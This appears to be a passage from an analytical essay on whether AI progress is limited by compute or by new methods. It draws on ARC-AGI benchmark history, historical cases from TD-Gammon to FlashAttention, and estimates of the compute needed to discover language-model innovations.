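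Prices for the first test fell even faster. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* records a July 2026 score of 89% on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents a puzzle. o3's smaller run cost 1,300 times as much per puzzle and its larger run 228,000 times as much, and both scored lower. At Epoch AI's average rate, the amount of computing a dollar buys roughly doubled in the 19 months after the o3 runs. Most of the saving must have come from other sources, such as better models, more efficient software and training on similar puzzles, though list prices also depend on each company's profit margin.

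Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need very little compute. Case and Danger solved 13% of the public ones with a program that has no neural network and runs for 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*).

### Practice on similar puzzles

A company can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the ARC format, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of examples, enough to cover most kinds of rule in the private test. The foundation believes leading models have been trained in this kind of way, by accident or on purpose.

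Chollet and colleagues' best evidence that models have trained on ARC data is an answer from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions did not mention the test or say which number stood for which colour. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the usual ARC colours. Chollet and colleagues say this strongly suggests that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but they could not measure how much that data raised the score.

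Companies had a growing reason to practise for the test. Four leading laboratories reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025, and the contest's prize fund grew from $20,000 in 2020 to $2 million in 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3: the model or the software?

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns a game. If a good human tester finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the level's score is

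(h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human. A model that takes ten times as many actions would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human figure. Squaring makes steady improvement look sudden. A model that needs four times as many actions as a person scores 6%. If its successor needs twice as many, it scores 25%, and a third model that matches the person scores 100%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI blamed the test setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that keeping the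 reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize has since tested several models on the harder private games with both its standard setup and an adapter that preserves their reasoning:

| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
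| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best score on the standard setup. The adapter clearly mattered a lot, but the title goes too far, because the model had also improved greatly. On the standard setup, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

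Astra scored higher in runs that cost less, so spending more on each game does not explain its results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard run with medium reasoning cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%. The run at the highest setting cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $20 a game or less.

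### What changed each time

| Rise | Inputs known to have changed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, from 5% to 87.5% | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, tokens per puzzle, practice on public puzzles | Training compute, details of the base model, effect of the practice |
| ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 95.8% | Newer models, better surrounding software, much lower prices | Training compute of the leading models, amount of practice on similar puzzles |
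| ARC-AGI-3, from 0.5% to 81.2% on the standard setup | Newer models | Training compute, amount of practice on similar games |

ARC Prize attributes the first rise to models reasoning during the test. For later progress, it stresses that a model also needs enough knowledge of the subject and a reliable way to check its answers. This explanation gives little indication of how much training compute a model needs to acquire that knowledge. Without figures from the laboratories, outsiders can't calculate an enabling threshold for any of the three tests.

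### Could input trends have dated the rises?

A forecast based only on input trends would have missed the date when models reached 85% on ARC-AGI-1. Language models had gained five points in four years, and a straight line through those scores reaches that level in about 2088. An observer who also followed methods would have done better. OpenAI's o1, released three months before the o3 announcement, had already scored much higher than GPT-4o, and contest scores were also rising.

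The rise on ARC-AGI-2 was easier to foresee. By the end of 2025, reasoning models were improving quickly and Gemini had reached 54% with extra software. A forecast that scores would reach 85% during 2026 would have been reasonable, but it would have relied on early scores as well as inputs.

In early tests on ARC-AGI-3, software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reached 99% across the public games without changing the weights of the Claude models they used (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). They reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the higher score, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, existing models could evidently do far more than their official scores reflected. The foundation had predicted in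 its launch paper that companies would build the best ideas from such software into their own products, but gave no date.

The time from a test's release to a very high score fell from five years for ARC-AGI-1 to at most 20 months for ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, it was under six months with the adapter. If training compute grew at a steady 4.1-fold a year, it would have increased more than 1,000-fold during the first period, about tenfold during the second and less than twofold during the third. At that rate, the three times would have been equal if each test had needed the same increase in compute.

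The shorter waits are weak evidence that compute determined when scores rose. ARC-AGI-1 came out years before anyone had trained a strong reasoning model, but by the time the later tests came out, companies already had such models and were improving them. The tests also drew more attention, with the number of contest teams growing from 913 in 2020 to 8,466 in 2026. Compute, money, data and software all increased together, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

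ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas. Forecasts based only on input trends and published before its release would test the claim more fairly than reconstructing the earlier rises with hindsight.

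## Breakthroughs that more compute explains poorly

Unlike the ARC-AGI results, some advances needed very little computation or used existing machines and models, so a shortage of compute is easier to rule out. Six examples are a backgammon program from 1992, two changes to deep networks from 2015, a small neural network for shogi and chess from 2018, and, from 2022, a way of prompting language models and a faster way of calculating attention. None of them conclusively refutes the compute explanation.

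### Backgammon on a workstation

In backgammon, two players roll dice, race their pieces around a board in opposite directions and can send an opponent's lone piece back to the start. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a neural network to play by having it play itself, starting from random weights. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, used a method that Sutton had published in 1988. It compares each prediction with the next one:

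change in w = α × (P(t+1) − P(t)) × [g(t) + λ × g(t−1) + λ² × g(t−2) + …]

P(t) is the network's estimate at step t that White will win, g(t) is how much that estimate would change if the weight w changed slightly, and α sets the size of the step. If the estimate rises from 0.55 to 0.62 after a move, training slightly raises the estimate from before the move. Tesauro set λ to 0.7, so the position one move earlier gets 70% of the correction and the position two moves earlier gets 49%. After the last move, the actual result replaces the next prediction.

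The best network had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a typical commercial backgammon program. An identical network that learned from a human expert's choices in over 15,000 positions won 59.4%. Tesauro then added hand-designed descriptions of the board and called the program TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, and that top players changed some opening moves after studying the program's analysis.

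The 40-unit network had about 8,000 weights. It trained on 200,000 games of about 55 turns each, with some 20 legal moves to score at each turn. Scoring the moves takes 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP, and adjusting the weights brings the total to perhaps 5 × 10¹², a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train AlexNet. On the workstation LeCun used to train the 1989 digit reader, this would have taken about eight months. A network with ten hidden units needed a quarter as many games and would have taken about two weeks. Someone could therefore have trained a modest version in about 1988, as soon as Sutton published the method.

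A four-year delay is a small problem for the compute explanation, but Go is a bigger one. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, based their plain 9 × 9 Go network on Tesauro's approach. It had the same number of hidden units as his network but needed more than three times as many games just to beat a weak program. Matthews (2006), in *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games*, reports that later attempts at chess and Go had "little success". When AlphaGo Zero mastered Go from self-play alone, it used about 30 billion times as much compute as the backgammon network. The enabling threshold evidently depends on both the method and the task, and TD-Gammon's success did not indicate what it would be for Go.

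Tesauro suggested several reasons why backgammon was easier. The dice push self-play into varied positions and ensure that even random games end. A small change in position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. Simple rules such as "lone pieces are bad" are enough to beat most human beginners, so the network had a good starting point for learning subtler ones.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much temporal difference learning mattered by replacing it with a much cruder method. They made random changes to a network's weights, played the altered version against the original, and moved the weights 5% of the way towards the altered version if it won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained. They concluded that temporal difference learning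 had helped but was not essential, and that much of the success was due to the game itself. They also say that researchers had largely abandoned self-play after early experiments with draughts and noughts and crosses.

If trial and error was nearly enough, researchers did not have to wait for Sutton's 1988 method. They still needed a machine that could play hundreds of thousands of games, which supports the compute explanation. Tesauro wrote of using "massive computing power" for training. I would read the dates differently if anyone had tried and failed on the machines of the early 1980s, but there seems to be no record of a comparable attempt.

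### Deeper networks

By 2014 the best image classifiers had around 20 layers, and researchers were finding it hard to train deeper ones. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, dealt with one cause, which is that each layer's inputs keep shifting as training changes the layers before it. For every unit, their method takes the values from a batch of training examples and rescales them:

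x̂ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network can then stretch or shift the result using two learned numbers.

A version of GoogLeNet took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding batch normalisation alone reduced this to 13.3 million. When Ioffe and Szegedy also raised the learning rate fivefold and adjusted a few other settings, it fell to 2.1 million. Without normalisation, the higher learning rate made the weights grow too large for the computer to represent.

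Researchers had known since at least 1998 that networks learn faster when their inputs are scaled to a standard range. In 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy extended this to the inputs of the layers inside the network, and they also showed the benefit on a small digit-recognition network with three layers of 100 units. Training that network took about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP, less than training Tesauro's backgammon player. Tesauro's workstation could have done it in about five days, and the digit dataset had been available since 1998, so the demonstration was possible 17 years earlier.

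The other change concerned a stranger problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network with 34 layers made more mistakes than one with 18, even on its own training images. This should not happen, because the deeper network could copy the shallower one and use its extra layers to pass the signal along unchanged. Training for three times as long did not help. Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

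y = F(x) + x

If a block has nothing useful to contribute, training only has to push F towards zero. The shortcut adds no weights and almost no arithmetic, but it reversed the result:

| Error on first guess | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.9% | 28.5% |
| With shortcuts | 27.9% | 25.0% |

A residual network with 152 layers needed about 40% less arithmetic per image than VGG-19, a leading network from 2014. A group of residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

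Kaiming He and colleagues also trained a thin 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, using two graphics cards. Training took about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, estimated by counting operations. That is about a fortieth of AlexNet's total and close to what Cireşan and colleagues used for their digit network in 2010. CIFAR-10 was also available by then, but a team in 2010 would still have needed rectified units, which were brand new, and batch normalisation, which nobody had invented.

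Compute explains why researchers became interested in deep networks better than it explains why they took five years to make them work. In the table, the shortcuts made almost no difference to accuracy at 18 layers, so researchers working with eight layers had little reason to look for them. The problem became pressing only when graphics cards made deeper networks practical to train. Another group published *highway networks*, which have adjustable shortcuts, in the same year, which suggests that both groups were responding to the same problem. But researchers already had enough compute in 2010 to train a deep, thin network that would have exposed it.

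### Asking a model to show its working

Chain-of-thought prompting required no additional training. The user gives a language model a few examples with the reasoning written out, and the model writes its own reasoning before answering. The model predicts each step from text that includes its earlier steps, so it can build on intermediate results. Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

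*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that a general instruction to think step by step, without any examples, raised the score of Google's PaLM from 12.5% to 43.0% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Taking the most common answer from 40 attempts at each problem raised the score to 70.1%, but required more computing power. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the instruction alone made no difference.

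The instruction also worked on the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, so anyone with access could have run the experiment about a year and a half before Wei and colleagues published theirs. Some users noticed something similar. *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes early attempts to get GPT-3 to work through a problem in stages, and a later comment calls it an early example of "inner-monologues" in language models. This suggests that the idea came quite soon after the model, and the formal tests came later.

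Compute was still necessary. Wei and colleagues found that the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. By the usual estimate, training GPT-3 on its 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which few organisations could have paid for before 2020.

The threshold of 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues found, however, was specific to the models of 2022 and the text used to train them. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey, suggests that the quality of the pretraining data also matters, and that grading only final answers may hide gradual improvement in the reasoning steps. DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters later solved contest problems by reasoning at length.

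### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

Chess allows a more direct test, because a new program can be run at the speed of an old machine. The LessWrong user hippke did this in a 2020 post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, using Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that evaluated positions with hand-written rules. A *hardware overhang* exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the available programs use them poorly.

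hippke simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of Stockfish and a series of older programs, limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. Old benchmarks then linked those limits to real machines. Stockfish fell to an Elo rating of 2,850, about Kasparov's level when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997, at a speed of 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 running at 100 MHz, which went on sale in 1994, manages about 70. On these figures, a home computer could have matched Deep Blue three years before the famous match. It would have examined only a few thousand positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

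The test simulated a 486, so nobody had to make Stockfish fit on a real one. hippke kept the memory at modern levels, which probably overstates the old machine's performance by a factor of about two. Stockfish's developers had also refined it through millions of test games on volunteers' computers, which nobody could have done in 1994. The advantage of the newer methods shrank on the slowest machines. At most, they were worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, or a little over ten years of hardware progress.

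Neural chess programs suit old machines less well. hippke tested Leela Chess Zero, which follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, and found that it needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. That difference is small, but some networks would not fit on an old machine. The comparison also leaves out training, which would have been infeasible on the computers of the 1990s.

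*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes hippke's reverse test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, while good desktop processors became only about eight times faster in those years. The extra speed was worth 189 Elo points, which is 30% to 50% of the gap between the engines, depending on the rating list used. hippke credits better methods with the rest. These figures are not fully consistent, because extra speed usually brings smaller and smaller gains in chess. If an eightfold increase closed no more than half the gap, a further fourfold increase should not have closed the other half. The games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less.

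### A neural network for ordinary processors

Part of Stockfish's later improvement came from a neural network designed for the processors that chess programs already used. The programmer Yu Nasu introduced the design, called NNUE (the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network"), in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish adopted it in 2020.

The design relies on a move changing very little on the board. In Stockfish's first version of it, each input stands for one piece on one square, combined with the position of a king. Each side has about 41,000 inputs, but at most 30 are active at once. The first layer has 256 units per side, so calculating it from scratch takes about 15,000 additions. An ordinary move switches one input off and another on, so the program only needs to subtract one column of weights and add another, which takes about 1,000 operations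 for both sides. The remaining layers take about 17,000 multiplications. A network of AlphaZero's size needs about 1.5 billion multiplications for each position, roughly 80,000 times as many.

The new evaluation made Stockfish roughly 80 to 100 Elo points stronger in its developers' tests, although the engine did not examine more positions. According to a 2023 comment under *Timeline for How did the engines improve since Deep Blue?*, on a chess question-and-answer site, Stockfish 14 examines fewer positions per second than Stockfish 10 but plays much better.

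A 486 would have had trouble running NNUE, since the weights alone take up about 21 megabytes. A 500 MHz PC from 1999 had enough memory and could multiply four pairs of small numbers at once. In theory it could have evaluated about 100,000 positions a second, not far below what Stockfish 8 can examine on such a machine.

Training provides the strongest argument that the method had to wait for more computing power. The network learns from positions that an existing program has searched and scored. Suppose it needs 100 million of them, and scoring each one means examining 10,000 further positions. A fast desktop from 2021 could do that in under four hours, but the 1999 PC would have needed three months. A small team with several PCs could have managed it, though the programs of 1999 would have scored positions less accurately than Stockfish. The early 2000s therefore seem a plausible earliest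 date for the method. Even if that estimate is ten years too early, faster hardware can't explain why chess programmers took two years to adopt a design that was already winning at shogi.

### The same attention with less memory traffic

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, gives the same result as ordinary attention, apart from rounding, but takes less time because it moves less data. A graphics card has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its processors. Ordinary attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, writes the whole table of scores to main memory and reads it back several times. A layer with 16 attention heads working on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens produces about a billion scores, which take up two gigabytes.

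FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory. But softmax divides each score's exponential by the total for the whole row, which isn't available until the program has processed every block. The program therefore keeps a running total and corrects its earlier results. In the example of the tired cat, the scores for "cat" and "sat" are 2 and 1, so their exponentials add up to 10.1 and "cat" gets a weight of 73%. When the program reaches "because", which has a score of 0, the total rises to 11.1, and the program multiplies the earlier weight by 10.1/11.1 to get the correct 67%.

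In the team's test on a layer of about this size, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion because the program recalculates some values instead of storing them. Measured in FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is therefore slightly less than 1, even though the calculation ran almost six times faster. Whole training runs sped up less. GPT-2 trained up to three times faster than with a widely used program, and BERT, an older language model, trained 15% faster than the previous speed record.

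FlashAttention could have been invented as early as about 2017, when the transformer appeared, because graphics cards had by then offered programmers a small, fast memory for ten years. Researchers at NVIDIA published the running-total trick in 2018. But FlashAttention would have helped less on the hardware of the time. The P100 cards that trained the first transformers could do about 29 sixteen-bit operations for every byte they read from main memory. The A100, from 2020, could do about 200, so it spent much more of its time waiting for data. Early transformers also handled sentences of perhaps 50 tokens, for which the table of scores is tiny. Faster chips and longer texts created much of the problem that FlashAttention solved.

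### What was missing

| Method | Gain | Hardware used | Earliest plausible date | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in backgammon | Strong play without human examples | One workstation for two weeks | About 1988 | 1992 |
| Batch normalisation | Up to 14 times fewer training steps | Google's servers, but a tiny network also showed the effect | 1998 | 2015 |
| Residual connections | Networks with over 100 layers | Two graphics cards for the small tests | 2010 | 2015 |
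| Chain-of-thought prompting | 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K | An existing language model | 2020 | 2022 |
| NNUE | 80 to 100 Elo points | Ordinary processors | Early 2000s | 2018 in shogi, 2020 in chess |
| FlashAttention | Attention almost six times faster | One type of graphics card | 2017 | 2022 |

The hardware needed to test batch normalisation, residual connections and NNUE was available between five and seventeen years before the methods themselves were published. Older work contained related ideas, but not the versions that mattered.

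Chain-of-thought prompting and FlashAttention both relied on large amounts of compute that others had already used to train models. Chain-of-thought prompting needed a model like GPT-3, and there was little reason to speed up attention before large transformers existed. Once those models existed, neither method had to wait for more computing power.

Backgammon is closer to a case where nobody had tried. Researchers had given up on self-play, and Tesauro expected little from training one network on the whole game. The two-year gap between NNUE's success in shogi and its adoption in chess also looks like simple neglect.

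### Famous cases and convenient thresholds

These examples can't show how often compute is the constraint, because they were chosen for needing so little of it. Lists that support the compute explanation have the opposite bias. AlexNet and AlphaGo became famous partly because they were large, surprising and expensive, while a technique that needs little compute to develop and doubles training speed seldom gets news coverage. Counting the cases on each side would mostly reflect how they were chosen.

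Fame can also make steady progress look like a breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found regular progress, apart from one jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress at the usual rate. People remember 1997 because steadily improving chess programs overtook the world champion that year. The date of that "breakthrough" therefore depended on Kasparov's rating as much as on Deep Blue's hardware.

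Failures are harder to find than successes. A few papers describe attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's backgammon success in Go and chess, but many disappointing experiments leave no record. If a hundred methods received enough compute and ten worked, a history of only those ten would make it seem that compute was always enough.

A compute threshold is also easy to find after a breakthrough, because one can choose the amount that the winning system used. The date when that amount became affordable depends on what "affordable" means. For AlexNet, it could be 1998 for a supercomputer, 2009 for a laboratory that needed one training run, or later for a laboratory that needed dozens. The range is so wide that the theory can fit almost any date.

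Sceptics can also choose the test that suits their case. Batch normalisation looks 17 years late if the tiny digit reader counts as a fair test, but if only a large ImageNet classifier counts, it arrived within about a year of GoogLeNet, the network it improved. The dates in the table also assume that somebody already knew which design to build, so they are the earliest possible dates, not the likely dates of discovery.

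A fairer test would define "affordable" in advance and date every important component of a current language model in the same way. Researchers would still have to choose between counting the components and weighting them by their gains. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most components showed their benefit in tiny models and saved less than half the compute, so a simple count would favour ideas as the explanation. Two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the total improvement, so weighting by gain would favour compute.

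## How much compute it takes to discover a method

A breakthrough takes more compute than the successful training run alone, because researchers first have to find the method and convince themselves that it works. Peter Barnett (2025) made the first systematic estimate of how much compute this takes for language models, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

### Thirty-six innovations

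Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including network designs, ways of preparing text, and software for spreading work over many chips. Barnett chose techniques because developers used them, regardless of how often they were cited, so the list depends less on fame than a history of breakthroughs does. It still contains only successes.

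For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper, estimated the compute for every model trained in it, including the tests of variants, and added up the results. Barnett also recorded the peak speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations a second, because some techniques need many chips but very little calculation. These are some of the estimates:

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the paper (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
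|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO (splits a model's training memory across chips) | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| SwiGLU units | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1,440 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not known |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | not known |
| Multi-token prediction (guessing several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not known |

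Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount of calculation. Most of these give the same result as an older program but use the hardware better, so a few training steps are enough to test them. But the tests could still use a lot of hardware. One technique for dividing a model among chips used a cluster with the same peak speed as about 480 H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2023.

Among the other 27, the compute used in each paper grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Barnett puts the growth in performance per dollar at only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on a typical innovation's experiments must have nearly doubled each year. The training compute of notable models grew faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so demonstrating a typical innovation took less and less compute relative to training the models that would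 use it.

Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow the discovery of methods dramatically.

The compute needed to discover a method has risen a lot over time. On Barnett's list, nine of the eleven innovations from 2020 or earlier could have been discovered with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but none of the eight from 2024 could. Barnett expected the median innovation to require 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s by 2028 if the trends continued.

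The hardware result is also less certain than the compute result. Barnett could establish the hardware for only 23 innovations, and ten of the other 13 used more than 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s running at a third of their peak speed would take about six weeks to do 10²² FLOP of experiments, and more than four years to repeat the multi-token prediction experiments.

The count also leaves out how valuable each innovation was. A method's value is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to discover. The transformer supplied most of the improvement in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, yet only three of the 27 innovations used less compute in their experiments. Chinchilla's rule, the second most important innovation in their calculation, took over 2,000 times as much compute to establish as the transformer.

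### What the papers leave out

Barnett's totals omit unpublished failed experiments, earlier research that an innovation built on, and later work to confirm that the innovation still helped in large models. The transformer's total, for example, leaves out the experiments that produced attention, residual connections and layer normalisation. The list also excludes post-training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, and anything that companies kept secret.

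Barnett's total for the compute used to discover the transformer is less than twice what it took to train the paper's larger model. But the team tried many variants. If they ran the equivalent of a hundred full trainings of the smaller model, the variants alone took 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, eight times Barnett's total.

DeepSeek-V3 gives another rough check. Five of the innovations on the list came from DeepSeek, and their published experiments add up to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 16% of the compute for the final pretraining run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. If DeepSeek divided its compute the same way, it used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on everything else, and the published experiments account for less than 2% of that. Much of the rest will have gone to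 unrelated projects, but failed experiments could still have used far more compute than the published ones.

Barnett calls the published figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The compute they needed could have been lower than these figures, because a team with less compute could run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

### If computers had stopped improving

Some people in online debates about AI progress object more strongly, arguing that the published experiments leave out the trial and error behind them, so most of the discoveries would never have happened if compute had stayed fixed. Researchers short of compute, they say, would have spent their time on hand-made tweaks with no lasting value. Even a team with the right idea could have tested it only on a toy problem, and few people would have paid attention.

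If this is right, experiments that run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones make methods and hardware look more independent than they are. They measure how well a finished method works on a given computer, but not how much computing it took to find the method.

Barnett's figures can be used for a crude test. Suppose chips had stopped improving in 2012 and a research group could afford fifty of the cards that trained AlexNet. The group could have done about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP of experiments a year at the speed those cards reached in practice. The published experiments for the transformer would have taken less than three weeks, or about five months with the hundred extra runs. Eight of the 27 innovations with measurable compute would have fitted into a year, but the experiments behind Chinchilla's rule would have taken more than 130 years.

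So the objection seems right for most of the later innovations but doubtful for the transformer. Even for the transformer, the test assumes that the group already had the idea and knew what to try, and it leaves out memory. A group that could never train a larger model would also have had less reason to care about one that scaled well.

Others in the same debates reply that researchers usually find methods in many small runs and know roughly what to expect before they try a big one. The DeepSeek figures support this, since the published experiments for each of its innovations took about 5% or less of the final run's compute. The two sides are partly arguing about different restrictions. A limit on only the very largest training runs would have left most experiments like DeepSeek's possible, whereas a halt to all growth in compute since 2012 would have ruled many of them out.

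### Finding an idea and recognising it

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and AlphaGo and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s. Researchers then had good ideas, he said, but could give only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thought compute had since grown so much that researchers no longer obviously needed much more of it to prove an idea.

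His examples were AlexNet, which used two graphics cards, and the transformer. He said no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 cards, which together would equal about two of today's. The reasoning behind o1, he said, was arguably not the most compute-heavy work either. He thought companies had become so absorbed in scaling up one recipe that there were now "more companies than ideas". He accepted that building the best possible system takes far more compute than proving an idea.

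Sutskever had a stake in this argument. His company, SSI, had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that rivals divide their compute among many projects and need much of it to serve customers. His figures for the transformer agree with Barnett's, but both cover the compute the successful team used after it had chosen what to work on.

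Patel pointed out that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that researchers adopted it as it kept working at larger scales. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, without the compute of a leading laboratory, would know which of fifty ideas was the next transformer.

A hypothetical budget shows why this is hard. Testing fifty ideas at 10²¹ FLOP each takes 5 × 10²² FLOP. Testing all fifty at 10¹⁹, the best ten at 10²⁰ and the best two at 10²¹ takes 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 14 times less. The transformer would easily pass the first round of these smaller tests, since by the fitted curves it was about 40 times more efficient than an LSTM at that scale. But the same round would eliminate Chinchilla's rule, because at 10¹⁹ FLOP it gave almost the same result as the rule it replaced.

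Forethought points out that one test is enough to measure a method whose gain is the same at every scale, but a method whose gain varies with scale must be tested at many scales. Several small tests may be enough if they show the gain rising steadily. If the gain appears only in large models, somebody has to run a large experiment or risk using the method untested.

### Do researchers invent what their computers suit?

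Methods that work best at large scale seem to support the claim that breakthroughs wait for compute, but researchers may also develop such methods because they expect compute to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses this possibility using the economists' idea of *directed technical change*, which is that inventors work on whatever they expect to pay off. Where wages are high, for example, they have more reason to design machines that save labour.

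The paper compares two simple models of AI capability C, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute:

- C = A × T
- C = min(A, T) × T

In the first model, doubling A always doubles capability. In the second, better methods help only when there is enough compute to use them. With A = 1,000 and T = 100, the second model gives C = 100 × 100 = 10,000. Doubling A changes nothing, but doubling T raises C to 40,000. The second model is meant as an extreme case, but the real gains from scale-dependent methods resemble it more than they resemble the first.

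The second model could describe all the methods that exist to be found, or only those that people have chosen to look for. A laboratory that expects to train on ten times more compute next year has little reason to perfect a small model, and one without much compute can't test a method meant for huge models. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

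Timing alone can't show that a breakthrough needed the compute that came before it, because new methods would appear soon after the compute to use them under either explanation. If methods have compute thresholds, the compute was necessary. If researchers were following the available compute, a different method that needed less compute might have done the same job years earlier, but nobody was looking for it.

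The clearest test of whether compute thresholds are real is to have able people work for a long time on a fixed, small budget. If the thresholds are real, progress should soon level off. The paper reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That equals the rate it gives for the largest models, based on Gundlach and colleagues, and is well above the 1.5-fold rate for small ones. Programmers compete to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, and these contests attract effort that small models usually lack. KataGo's 50-fold saving in compute over ELF OpenGo also suggests that methods can improve greatly on a small budget.

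This gives some support to directed technical change but is far from conclusive. GPT-2 was much larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Shorter training time may also come partly from better use of chips, and people working on small models can borrow ideas that laboratories developed for big ones.

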